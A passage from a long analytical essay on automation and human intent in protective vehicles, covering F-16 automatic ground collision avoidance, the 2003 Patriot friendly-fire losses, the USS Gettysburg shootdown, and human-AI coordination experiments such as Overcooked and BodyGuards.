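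The cockpit display may add to the temptation. As the aircraft nears the takeover point, two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other and meet when the recovery starts. They let the pilot anticipate the takeover or pull up first, but they also show how low the pilot can go. The test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default. Since pilots would find the limit anyway, showing it seems better than letting the takeover surprise them.

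### The pilot's power to refuse

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or switch the whole system off. According to Edwards AFB, the checklist includes making sure that the system is on. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

So the pilot still has the higher authority, and the software acts only when the pilot does not use it. A pilot who is disoriented rather than unconscious might cancel a correct recovery because the aircraft seems to be rolling the wrong way. The designers accepted this risk, and the timing example suggests they were right to, since a system that pilots could not override would have had little chance of being installed.

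### Other aircraft

The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, and Israel has a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for its F-16s. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a version tested on uncrewed aircraft and a Cirrus SR22, a small propeller plane. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no near-term plans for such a system on airliners.

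A related system prevents collisions between aircraft. It chooses from nine manoeuvres instead of one because the other aircraft may be anywhere and may move.

### What carries over to a separate shield vehicle

Late activation works on the F-16 because the ground stays where it was mapped, but a shield vehicle has to deal with a partner that moves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of its leader, and a simplified calculation shows how the last moment to act safely can disappear.

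Suppose an uncrewed wingman is closing on a piloted fighter at 20 metres per second and can accelerate away at 40 m/s². If the pilot flies straight, the wingman needs 20² ÷ (2 × 40) = 5 metres to stop closing, so it can wait until the gap is 35 metres and still keep 30 metres of separation. If the pilot turns towards it at 30 m/s², its net acceleration is only 10 m/s², and it has to react at 50 metres to keep the same separation. If the pilot turns towards it at 40 m/s², the wingman cannot stop closing while the turn lasts, however early it reacts. The latest safe moment to react therefore depends on what the pilot does next, even though waiting was meant to remove the need to predict that.

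An interceptor also has to decide earlier. The pull-up in the earlier example takes about three seconds, so the software can decide very late. An interceptor that needs 20 seconds to get into position has to commit while its partner still has many options. If it commits wrongly, it leaves its place and exposes its partner, so it cannot undo the mistake in a few seconds as the F-16 can. It also cannot safely default to doing nothing when the partner is relying on the shield.

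The method transfers more easily to the simplest tasks. A crash truck that brakes for an obstacle has a clear last moment to act, because it stops in a short distance and the obstacle is usually stationary. For other tasks, designers could at least copy the flight tests by asking crews to mark when they would want the shield vehicle to act, then measuring how much their answers differ.

Software can also correct a command gradually instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that stay as close to what the operator wants as safety allows, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers one such filter on an F-16 test jet. A shield vehicle could work this way, moving gradually towards a better position as the danger grows instead of committing all at once.

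*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* discusses a harder case, in which a system estimates the pilot's mental state and acts on the estimate. An abrupt takeover based on a guess could surprise pilots and damage their trust, but a system that always waits for lengthy confirmation would be little use when a pilot is suddenly incapacitated. The paper recommends rules for specific scenarios, backed by training. For example, a fighter pilot might agree before take-off that an uncrewed jet may move to block an incoming missile without asking, but must ask before leaving its position for any other reason.

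## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Automatic ground collision avoidance can wait until the pilot's intent hardly matters. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 could not wait, because there was at most a minute or so to decide whether an object on the radar was attacking. Each battery had launchers, a radar and a crew in a control van, and it protected troops on the ground largely automatically. Within two weeks, Patriots shot down two aircraft from their own side (friendly fire), killing three people.

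The batteries did well at their main job, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, reports that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

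### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

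The aircraft's descent had matched the software's stored flight-profile criteria for such missiles. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. It received no answer, which the software treated as a further sign of a missile. The crew fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

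The inquiry gives the crew about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, gives them less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference, which matters because the crew might have had time to ask another unit over the radio in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The inquiry also found that if the crew had held its fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

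The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The crew therefore had no reason to use the procedures for returning without IFF.

The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counts this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

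### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He and another F/A-18 were returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The two accounts of how it happened conflict.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. One battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each identification reinforced the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

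That confidence was justified only if the errors were independent. Suppose each battery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly seeing a missile. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only one time in a million. If a single cause misleads both, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to 1 in 1,000.

The other account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the losses. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby to get a second look before anything fired, but had left the batteries in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted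 only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired.

The effect of that order depended on the operating mode:

| Operating mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

This was the mode confusion that the German truck's designers worried about. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Standby, which had looked like an extra safeguard, turned a routine preparatory order into a firing order.

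In Hawley's account, the interceptor was looking for a ballistic missile that did not exist when its own seeker found White's F/A-18, so the software had not misread the aircraft. The Post notes that CENTCOM's summary does not explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, and a false track would explain it. But Hawley was writing 14 years later, and the full investigation reports are not public.

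The two accounts also differ on blame. CENTCOM said no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that CENTCOM's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight.

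### What silence proves

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because broken equipment and missing codes also cause silence. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

The value of silence also depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. If IFF had failed on just 1% of them, an invented but modest figure, the result would have been

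41,000 × 0.01 = 410 silent friendly flights

or about 46 for each of the nine enemy missiles.

The system then had to distinguish friend from enemy by flight path, which shows only an object's direction and speed. The Tornado was descending to land, and an anti-radiation missile also descends to hit a radar. Labelling the track a missile implied an intent to destroy the battery, but the radar had not measured intent, and the IFF reply was the only signal that could have corrected this guess.

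The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those available anywhere in the world, which made it more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for one. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Even a very accurate system does badly when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them were against friendly aircraft:

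2 ÷ 11 = 18%

A crew looking at a hostile symbol needs the 18% figure, not the one in 20,500. Patriot almost never shot at friendly aircraft, but that was a very poor reason to trust the symbol.

### Why the crews did not catch the errors

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what it tracked. Crews were supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix these faults and that operator training did not cover them.

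Automatic mode gave them few opportunities to do so. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic fire made sense there, since few friendly objects would be in the way and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode's speed against Iraqi Scud missiles, and its apparent success encouraged the Army to rely on it.

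Training reinforced the habit. Hawley describes a Patriot culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. An Army investigation criticised the training as "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

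The crew that shot down the Tornado was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found that this isolation was a general problem, because Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share or match their tracks.

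Planners could also have helped. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, but whoever wrote them had not accounted for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had complied, but it also faulted the rules themselves. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". His conclusion is fair, since a working transponder, narrower criteria or a call to a better-informed unit might each have saved the Tornado.

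### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This stopped the friendly fire, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

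To reveal hidden faults, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing these recommendations. The Defense Science Board proposed creating safe return corridors for aircraft, repairing Mode 4 and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions.

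The Army changed the Patriot's software and added oversight of firing decisions. It taught crews to question the system's classifications and trained them on incidents like those of 2003. It also tested a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion level because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement.

Hawley reports that in the 2006 test, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", and that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and operators still moved on before they became truly proficient.

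### Automation or training?

One view is that the Patriot system had too much control. The Defense Science Board called its operation "largely automatic" and a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. An Army general described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and Hawley adds that people are bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right.

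The other view is that the Army gave a useful machine to badly prepared crews. Its own investigation called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Better-trained operators might have questioned whether a lone track in a sky full of returning aircraft was really an anti-radiation missile. Automatic mode would also be hard to give up, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

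Hawley accepts much of both views, and argues that the training failed because the Army had not recognised how much automation changed the job. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning against relying on automatic mode, and one of the Army's investigators later said it had predicted everything that happened. The published version dates from 2005, two years after the shootdowns, so outsiders cannot easily check what the original predicted.

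The software classified the Tornado automatically, but the crew launched the missile that hit it, according to the RAF summary. Because the crew relied on the software's label, a rule that a human must approve each shot, like the one for the Air Force's uncrewed jets, would have changed little. Automatic firing may have been decisive in the F/A-18 shootdown. If Hawley's account is right, the same order would not have launched anything in semi-automatic mode.

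### USS *Gettysburg*, where people made the decision

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. This time the captain decided to fire, which suggests that automatic firing may not be the main cause of such losses.

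The pilot of the first jet saw the missile turn towards it, and both crew members ejected before the missile hit. The second jet's crew lit the afterburners, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Many of the conditions from 2003 were present again. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly over the previous weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown".

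TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, just as the Tornado's crew did not know that their equipment had failed. With a clear warning that IFF was down, the sailors would have known not to treat a missing reply as information.

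Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything the crew could have known. The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for failing to voice concerns. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing factors: too little training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain, and poor cohesion across the group. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group whose air defence it was running.

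Stopping the attack was also difficult. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have spared the second crew its near miss. The delay was more dangerous for any other aircraft still on its way back.

This case supports the training view more than the view that blames automatic firing. But the investigation does not rule out automation in the broader sense as a cause, because the captain based the decision on a picture that faulty systems had helped to build. The case also casts some doubt on one of the Army's remedies, the Fire Coordination Center, because more people with better equipment can still share a false belief. Hawley compares the Center to the combat information centre on Aegis cruisers such as the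 *Gettysburg*.

The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and started 15 training initiatives. By December 2025, it had also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no officially confirmed friendly-fire loss of a crewed US aircraft in 2025. The Straits Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mid-East after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* includes an Associated Press list of recent cases, with none between the *Gettysburg* case and March 2026.

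That month, during the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also counts the three jets as friendly-fire losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* notes that CENTCOM did not say whether the missiles came from the ground, as Patriot missiles do, or from another aircraft.

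On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment. The pilot was in good condition, and the full investigation continues. Slayton (2026) cautions in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the Pentagon's standard term will now be "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". CENTCOM has not said how the other aircraft identified its target or what part software played.

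## Experiments with machines that must guess what a person will do

A shield vehicle often has to guess what its own partner intends. This ought to be easier than guessing the intent of an unknown object on a radar screen, as the Patriot crews had to, because the partners have the same goal and usually a radio. Some systems avoid guessing, but their methods don't work for an escort that has to move early. Crash trucks follow a path that someone has already driven, and automatic ground collision avoidance intervenes only when hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose.

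### Updating a guess when the partner slows down

Suppose an uncrewed boat is escorting a crewed one through a channel. The crew turns back on 10% of trips and slows down first in 80% of those cases. It also slows on 20% of the trips when it carries on, perhaps to check a chart. Out of 1,000 trips, the crew slows and turns back on 80, and slows but carries on on 180. The chance that a crew which has just slowed will turn back is therefore

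80 ÷ (80 + 180) = 0.31

This calculation is Bayes' rule. The crew will still probably carry on, but the escort's best action also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that closing in costs 8 if the crew turns back, because the boats might collide, and that holding off costs 1 if the crew carries on, because it leaves a gap in the protection:

| What the escort has observed | Chance of turning back | Expected cost of closing in | Expected cost of holding off |
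|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The crew slows | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| The crew keeps its speed | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The escort should close in at first and hold off once the crew slows, even though the crew will probably still carry on. Closing in and holding off carry the same average penalty when the chance of turning back is one in nine, or 11%, so the escort should hold off above that figure. An escort that acted on the most likely outcome would close in every time, with an average penalty of 0.8 per trip. Responding to the crew's slowing reduces this to 0.34.

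The result is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which analyses a robot that helps a person without knowing the person's goal, points out that the update depends on the person's whole pattern of behaviour, not just the action the robot saw. A cautious crew might slow on 60% of the trips on which it carries on. Slowing would then raise the chance of turning back only to 13%, barely enough to justify holding off.

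Software can also count the same evidence more than once. If it reads the crew's speed four times during one slowdown and treats the readings as independent, its estimate rises from 10% to 97%. The Patriot batteries that reinforced each other's mistakes had a similar problem.

### Robots that escort a person on foot

*BodyGuards* (Tian, Bao and Guo, 2026) applies prediction to an escort task. A human operator has to cross an unmapped building or cave to reach a target. Stationary threats are hidden along the way, each dangerous within a known distance and line of sight. Ground robots explore ahead, but in the simulations they can communicate with the operator only within 5 metres and with nothing in between, so they have to keep coming back to deliver their maps.

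The operator may enter only areas that the robots have mapped. The method also rules out any mapped area that an undiscovered threat just beyond the edge of the map could reach. It then picks a temporary goal on the edge of the remaining safe area and sends the operator there by the shortest safe path.

A returning robot has to find the operator, who does not know it is coming. The robot assumes that the operator is either following the planned path at a fixed top speed (0.3 metres per second in the simulations) or waiting at the temporary goal. It then chooses the meeting point that should get the operator to the target soonest.

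The team compared the method with six alternatives, running each five times per case. One alternative was the same method without the rule about undiscovered threats, and it failed every time. The other five all got the operator to the target:

| Average time for the operator to arrive | *BodyGuards* | POI, an explorer that also considers the target | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one robot | 528 s | 600 s | 580–784 s |
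| Office, two robots | 682 s | 687 s | 838–874 s |
| Cave, one robot | 731 s | 933 s | 835–996 s |
| Cave, two robots | 1,094 s | 1,115 s | 1,148–1,312 s |

The method had the shortest arrival time in all four cases, but with two robots it beat POI by only 5 seconds in the office and 21 in the cave, which could easily be chance with five runs. Tian, Bao and Guo's own results with two robots show that POI found the target sooner in the office (580 seconds against 600) and gave the operator a shorter walk in the cave (194 metres against 202), although they say that the method did better on every measure.

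The abstract mentions "human-in-the-loop simulations", but the paper reports no group of participants. It describes one hardware run, in which two robots escorted an operator with a tablet through an office. One robot detected three danger areas after 450 seconds, and the operator received the warning 22 seconds later. The operator reached the target safely after 1,350 seconds.

No reported run includes an operator who ignores the plan. An operator who took a different corridor at 0.3 metres per second would be out of the 5-metre communication range within 17 seconds, and a wall could cut the link sooner. The robot would then arrive at an empty meeting point. The method's reported robustness to poor communication, with a range as short as 1 metre, probably also depends on the operator following the plan, because at that range the robot must know almost exactly where to find the operator.

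An older study made the partner even more predictable. Garg, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Escort Teams via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated escorts to push moving obstacles away from a vehicle that drove straight to its goal. Three trained escorts protected it about as well as five in a fixed formation. The researchers tested the escorts with erratic obstacles and with a vehicle that changed size, but not with a vehicle that changed course.

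### Why practice with copies fails with people

Developers often train game-playing programs through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. This method has produced programs that beat human experts at games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it works less well when the program and the person are on the same side.

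Two small example games show that a human's mistake can help a program in competition but hurt it in cooperation. In the competitive game, the program plans for the strongest reply, which would give it 3 points. If the human makes a mistake, it scores 7. In the cooperative game, the program chooses a move that leads to 8 points if the human replies correctly. If the human picks the other reply, both get 1, the worst possible result. Similarly, in the pursuit games, an attacker's mistake helped the defence, but a pilot's mistake could ruin it.

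To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. They can easily get in each other's way or both go for the same job. The self-play programs did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a simulated human that the team had trained to imitate recorded players. A program that had practised with a separate simulated human did considerably better. The same pattern appeared with real people, but was weaker.

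Human error is only part of the explanation, because self-play programs also fail with each other when they were trained separately. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each reach a different goal. Agents trained together scored 990 out of a possible 1,000, but groups of agents from separate training runs scored only 77.

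There are 24 equally good ways to divide four goals among four agents. The agents in each training run learn one of these, known as a convention, and never have to deal with the others. Agents from different runs may therefore head for the same goal and block each other, although each would have succeeded with copies of itself.

How much an unfamiliar partner lowers the score depends on the task. In an *Overcooked* kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, agents trained by self-play scored 200 with copies of themselves but only 10 with independently trained partners. In a kitchen where each cook can work separately, the score only fell from 500 to 499. An interceptor whose path depends on the pilot's next turn is closer to the first case, while a decoy on its own route is closer to the second.

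### Practising with varied partners

The usual remedy is to train the machine with many different simulated partners. The goal is zero-shot coordination, in which the machine works well with a new partner without practising with them first. Four recent studies test different versions of this approach with real people.

Kang and colleagues create variety by penalising simulated partners for entering certain states, such as a particular spot in the kitchen, so they have to find another way to do the job. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners. They include half-trained partners to represent less skilled people. They also train the machine to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires predicting the partner's move.

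Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that a variety of partners is not enough. Their machine learns to recognise which of its simulated teams the current play resembles, and during training it earns a bonus for moving the play towards that of the better teams. The machine in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a record of its last five rounds with a partner and uses that record to choose its actions, without retraining.

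All four studies tested their machines in *Overcooked*:

| Study | People | Result with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 63.5 points, against 53.0, 51.0 and 40.5 |
| Sheng and Paleja, one person and a machine | 10 | 251.4 points, against 217.0 and 173.7, in one of three kitchens |
| Sheng and Paleja, two people and a machine | 20, in 10 pairs | 479.1 points, against 435.1 and 423.0, in one of three kitchens |
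| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Highest score in all five kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Significantly higher score than five other methods |

The scores cannot be compared between rows because the kitchens and game lengths differ. The improvements are moderate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the new machine led the best alternative by 10.5 points, or about half a soup per round, and half of the participants named it as their favourite. The team-steering method had a statistically significant advantage in only one of three kitchens for each team size, and its participants still trusted the machines less than their human teammates.

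Each study found its own method best, and none compared the four new methods with each other. All four beat an older method called MEP, which trains a machine with a deliberately varied set of partners. That supports the claim that varying the partners alone leaves room for improvement.

The practice partners used by Zhang and colleagues varied less than those of an older method called CoMeDi, scoring 0.30 against 0.43 on a scale where zero means that all partners would act identically. Yet the machine trained with CoMeDi's partners did worse with people. Varying the kitchens may have helped more than adding further differences between partners, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

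Kang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and tested the resulting machines with independently trained partners in one kitchen. The full method scored 168. It scored 142 without the part that predicts the partner's next action, and 38 without the specially varied partners. In that kitchen, being ready for different partners mattered much more than predicting the next move. However, Zhang and colleagues found a clear drop in performance when they removed prediction from their own machine.

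### Inferring the goal, asking and signalling

The machine built by Zhang and colleagues predicted people's next movements better than chance, but its internal record of a partner mainly captured the partner's skill rather than their intentions. Information about skill was still useful. With a well-trained simulated partner, the machine put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last one, but with a poorly trained partner, it filled the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

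The machine also predicted people's movements more accurately when they played well. This suggests a problem for a shield vehicle, because a frightened or confused crew may be hardest to predict when it most needs protection. The experiment did not put its players under that kind of pressure, so this is only a plausible guess.

Other researchers directly study how a machine infers a person's goal. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), a person builds a structure in the video game *Minecraft* with an assistant that cannot see the plan and has to infer it from what the person builds. Each of the 16 participants in the human study built the same structure alone, with each of two kinds of software assistant, and with an expert human assistant. A vehicle experiment could usefully include an expert human assistant too, to show how well a capable person could guess under the same limits.

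People can also make their goals easier to infer. In the formal model in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person and the robot both know the robot's initial beliefs, so the person can predict how the robot will interpret each action and choose one partly for the information it gives. If the crew in the channel agreed to slow down only before turning back, and always did so, the escort could infer from their speed alone, without error, whether they planned to turn back.

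Otherwise the escort can ask the crew what it intends to do. In the channel example, a truthful answer is worth up to 0.7 after the crew has slowed, because that is the expected loss from the best action without it. If the crew has kept its speed, an answer is worth only about 0.2. If the distraction from each question adds a loss of 0.3, the escort should ask only when the crew has slowed. The answer also has to arrive before the escort must move, which may rule out questions in a dogfight.

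The recent *Overcooked* studies provide little evidence on this, since their machines work from observed play. Sheng and Paleja banned talking, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of explicit communication as a limitation. Real crews can talk, so a vehicle may be able to avoid some of the guessing these experiments make difficult.

A machine can send signals too, for example by announcing that it is about to drop back. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) call such signals assurances in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence people's trust in machines. A good assurance should prevent both misuse (relying on the machine too much) and disuse (switching it off or using it too little). The survey recommends judging an assurance by what people then do. It cites an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported,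 but their behaviour did not match.

### How guesses go wrong

The best-documented failure is a confident wrong guess. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a person standing near the plates and a finished soup is apparently about to serve it. The ideal plan is for the person to fetch an onion instead, so the machine plans for that and goes to get a plate. Both then do the same job, and neither fills the other pot.

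Sometimes a machine's training includes no example of what the person will do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so all the practice partners cook it. When a person wants to make tomato soup, the machine spoils the plan. More practice with efficient partners would not help, because none of them would choose tomatoes.

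A poor model of the person can be worse than none. When Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program an inaccurate model of its simulated partner, it sometimes got stuck and did much worse than a planner that assumed an ideal partner. The program did well when it had the exact model. An escort should therefore check its forecasts against what its partner does, and rely on them less when they are repeatedly wrong.

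Old information can mislead a machine in the same way. When Wang and colleagues replaced one simulated partner with another that had different habits, their machine needed one to six rounds to recover. An interceptor may not get that many attempts. Keeping more than five rounds of history made the machine perform worse, probably because the older rounds no longer described the current partner.

**Mutual adaptation**, in which both sides adjust to each other at once, is harder to study. Suppose the crewed boat and its escort both head for the left side of the channel. The conflict ends if only one moves to the right, but if both move, they meet again there, and boats that always respond this way will never get past each other. If each switches sides at random half the time, each attempt has a 50% chance of ending the conflict. A fixed rule that only the escort gives way ends it immediately.

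*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) says people are hard to simulate partly because they adapt to their partners, and it tested its machines with 25 human users instead. Real players in the later studies could adapt too, especially those who played eight rounds in a row with each machine in Wang and colleagues' study. But a team's score combines the person's learning with the machine's. The partner-switching test isolates the machine's learning, though its simulated partners changed when the experimenters replaced them, not in response to the machine.

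*BodyGuards* gives the clearest numbers on caution. Every run failed without the rule that kept the operator away from possible threats. In one simulation with a single robot that used the rule, the operator took 532 seconds to cover 90 metres, which would have taken 300 seconds at full speed. The operator presumably spent most of the extra 232 seconds waiting for information. The study does not test whether a slightly less cautious rule would have been faster and still safe.

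In *Overcooked*, a machine that waits too long lowers the score, but a low score alone doesn't show that waiting was the cause. Kang and colleagues use a better measure, the number of collisions between the person and the machine per soup delivered. A machine cannot do well on this measure by standing in a corner, unless the person can work just as fast alone. Their method had the fewest collisions per delivery.

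People may also change their behaviour in response to the machine. Suppose the crew in the channel notice that the escort drops back whenever they slow, and start slowing whenever they want more room. They now slow on 70% of the trips when they carry on, up from 20%, so slowing no longer signals what they will do. Neither side has made an obvious mistake, but if the escort still uses the old numbers, its average penalty rises from 0.34 to 0.79, almost as high as if it ignored the signal.

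The usual training data can miss how people change their behaviour when their partner is a machine. Carroll and colleagues built their simulated humans from recordings of people playing with other people, and both Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used the same recordings for theirs. Such models capture how people treat a human partner, but someone who finds the machine slow or stubborn may act quite differently. Tests with real players include these reactions, though the scores do not measure how much the players changed their behaviour.

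Sheng and Paleja's method tries to use this influence to steer the team towards better play. That could help a crew that has no plan, but it could be dangerous if the crew is doing something unusual for a good reason that the machine has no information about. Outside the laboratory, some F-16 test pilots also expected automatic collision avoidance to change how they flew.

### From kitchens to vehicles

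Researchers can reasonably learn from games. Hughes and Habli note that scoring goals in a video game with an AI teammate and flying an aircraft with one both involve solving clear problems and open-ended ones while controlling movement. Games also let researchers test dozens of people with several machines in an afternoon, without endangering anyone.

But the same review sorts human-AI teams into five types and questions whether findings carry over from one type to another. The two cooks in *Overcooked* have the same abilities, can usually swap jobs and work together for only a few minutes. A piloted fighter and its uncrewed escort cannot swap jobs, because only the fighter carries a person to protect. They may also be kilometres apart and work together for years.

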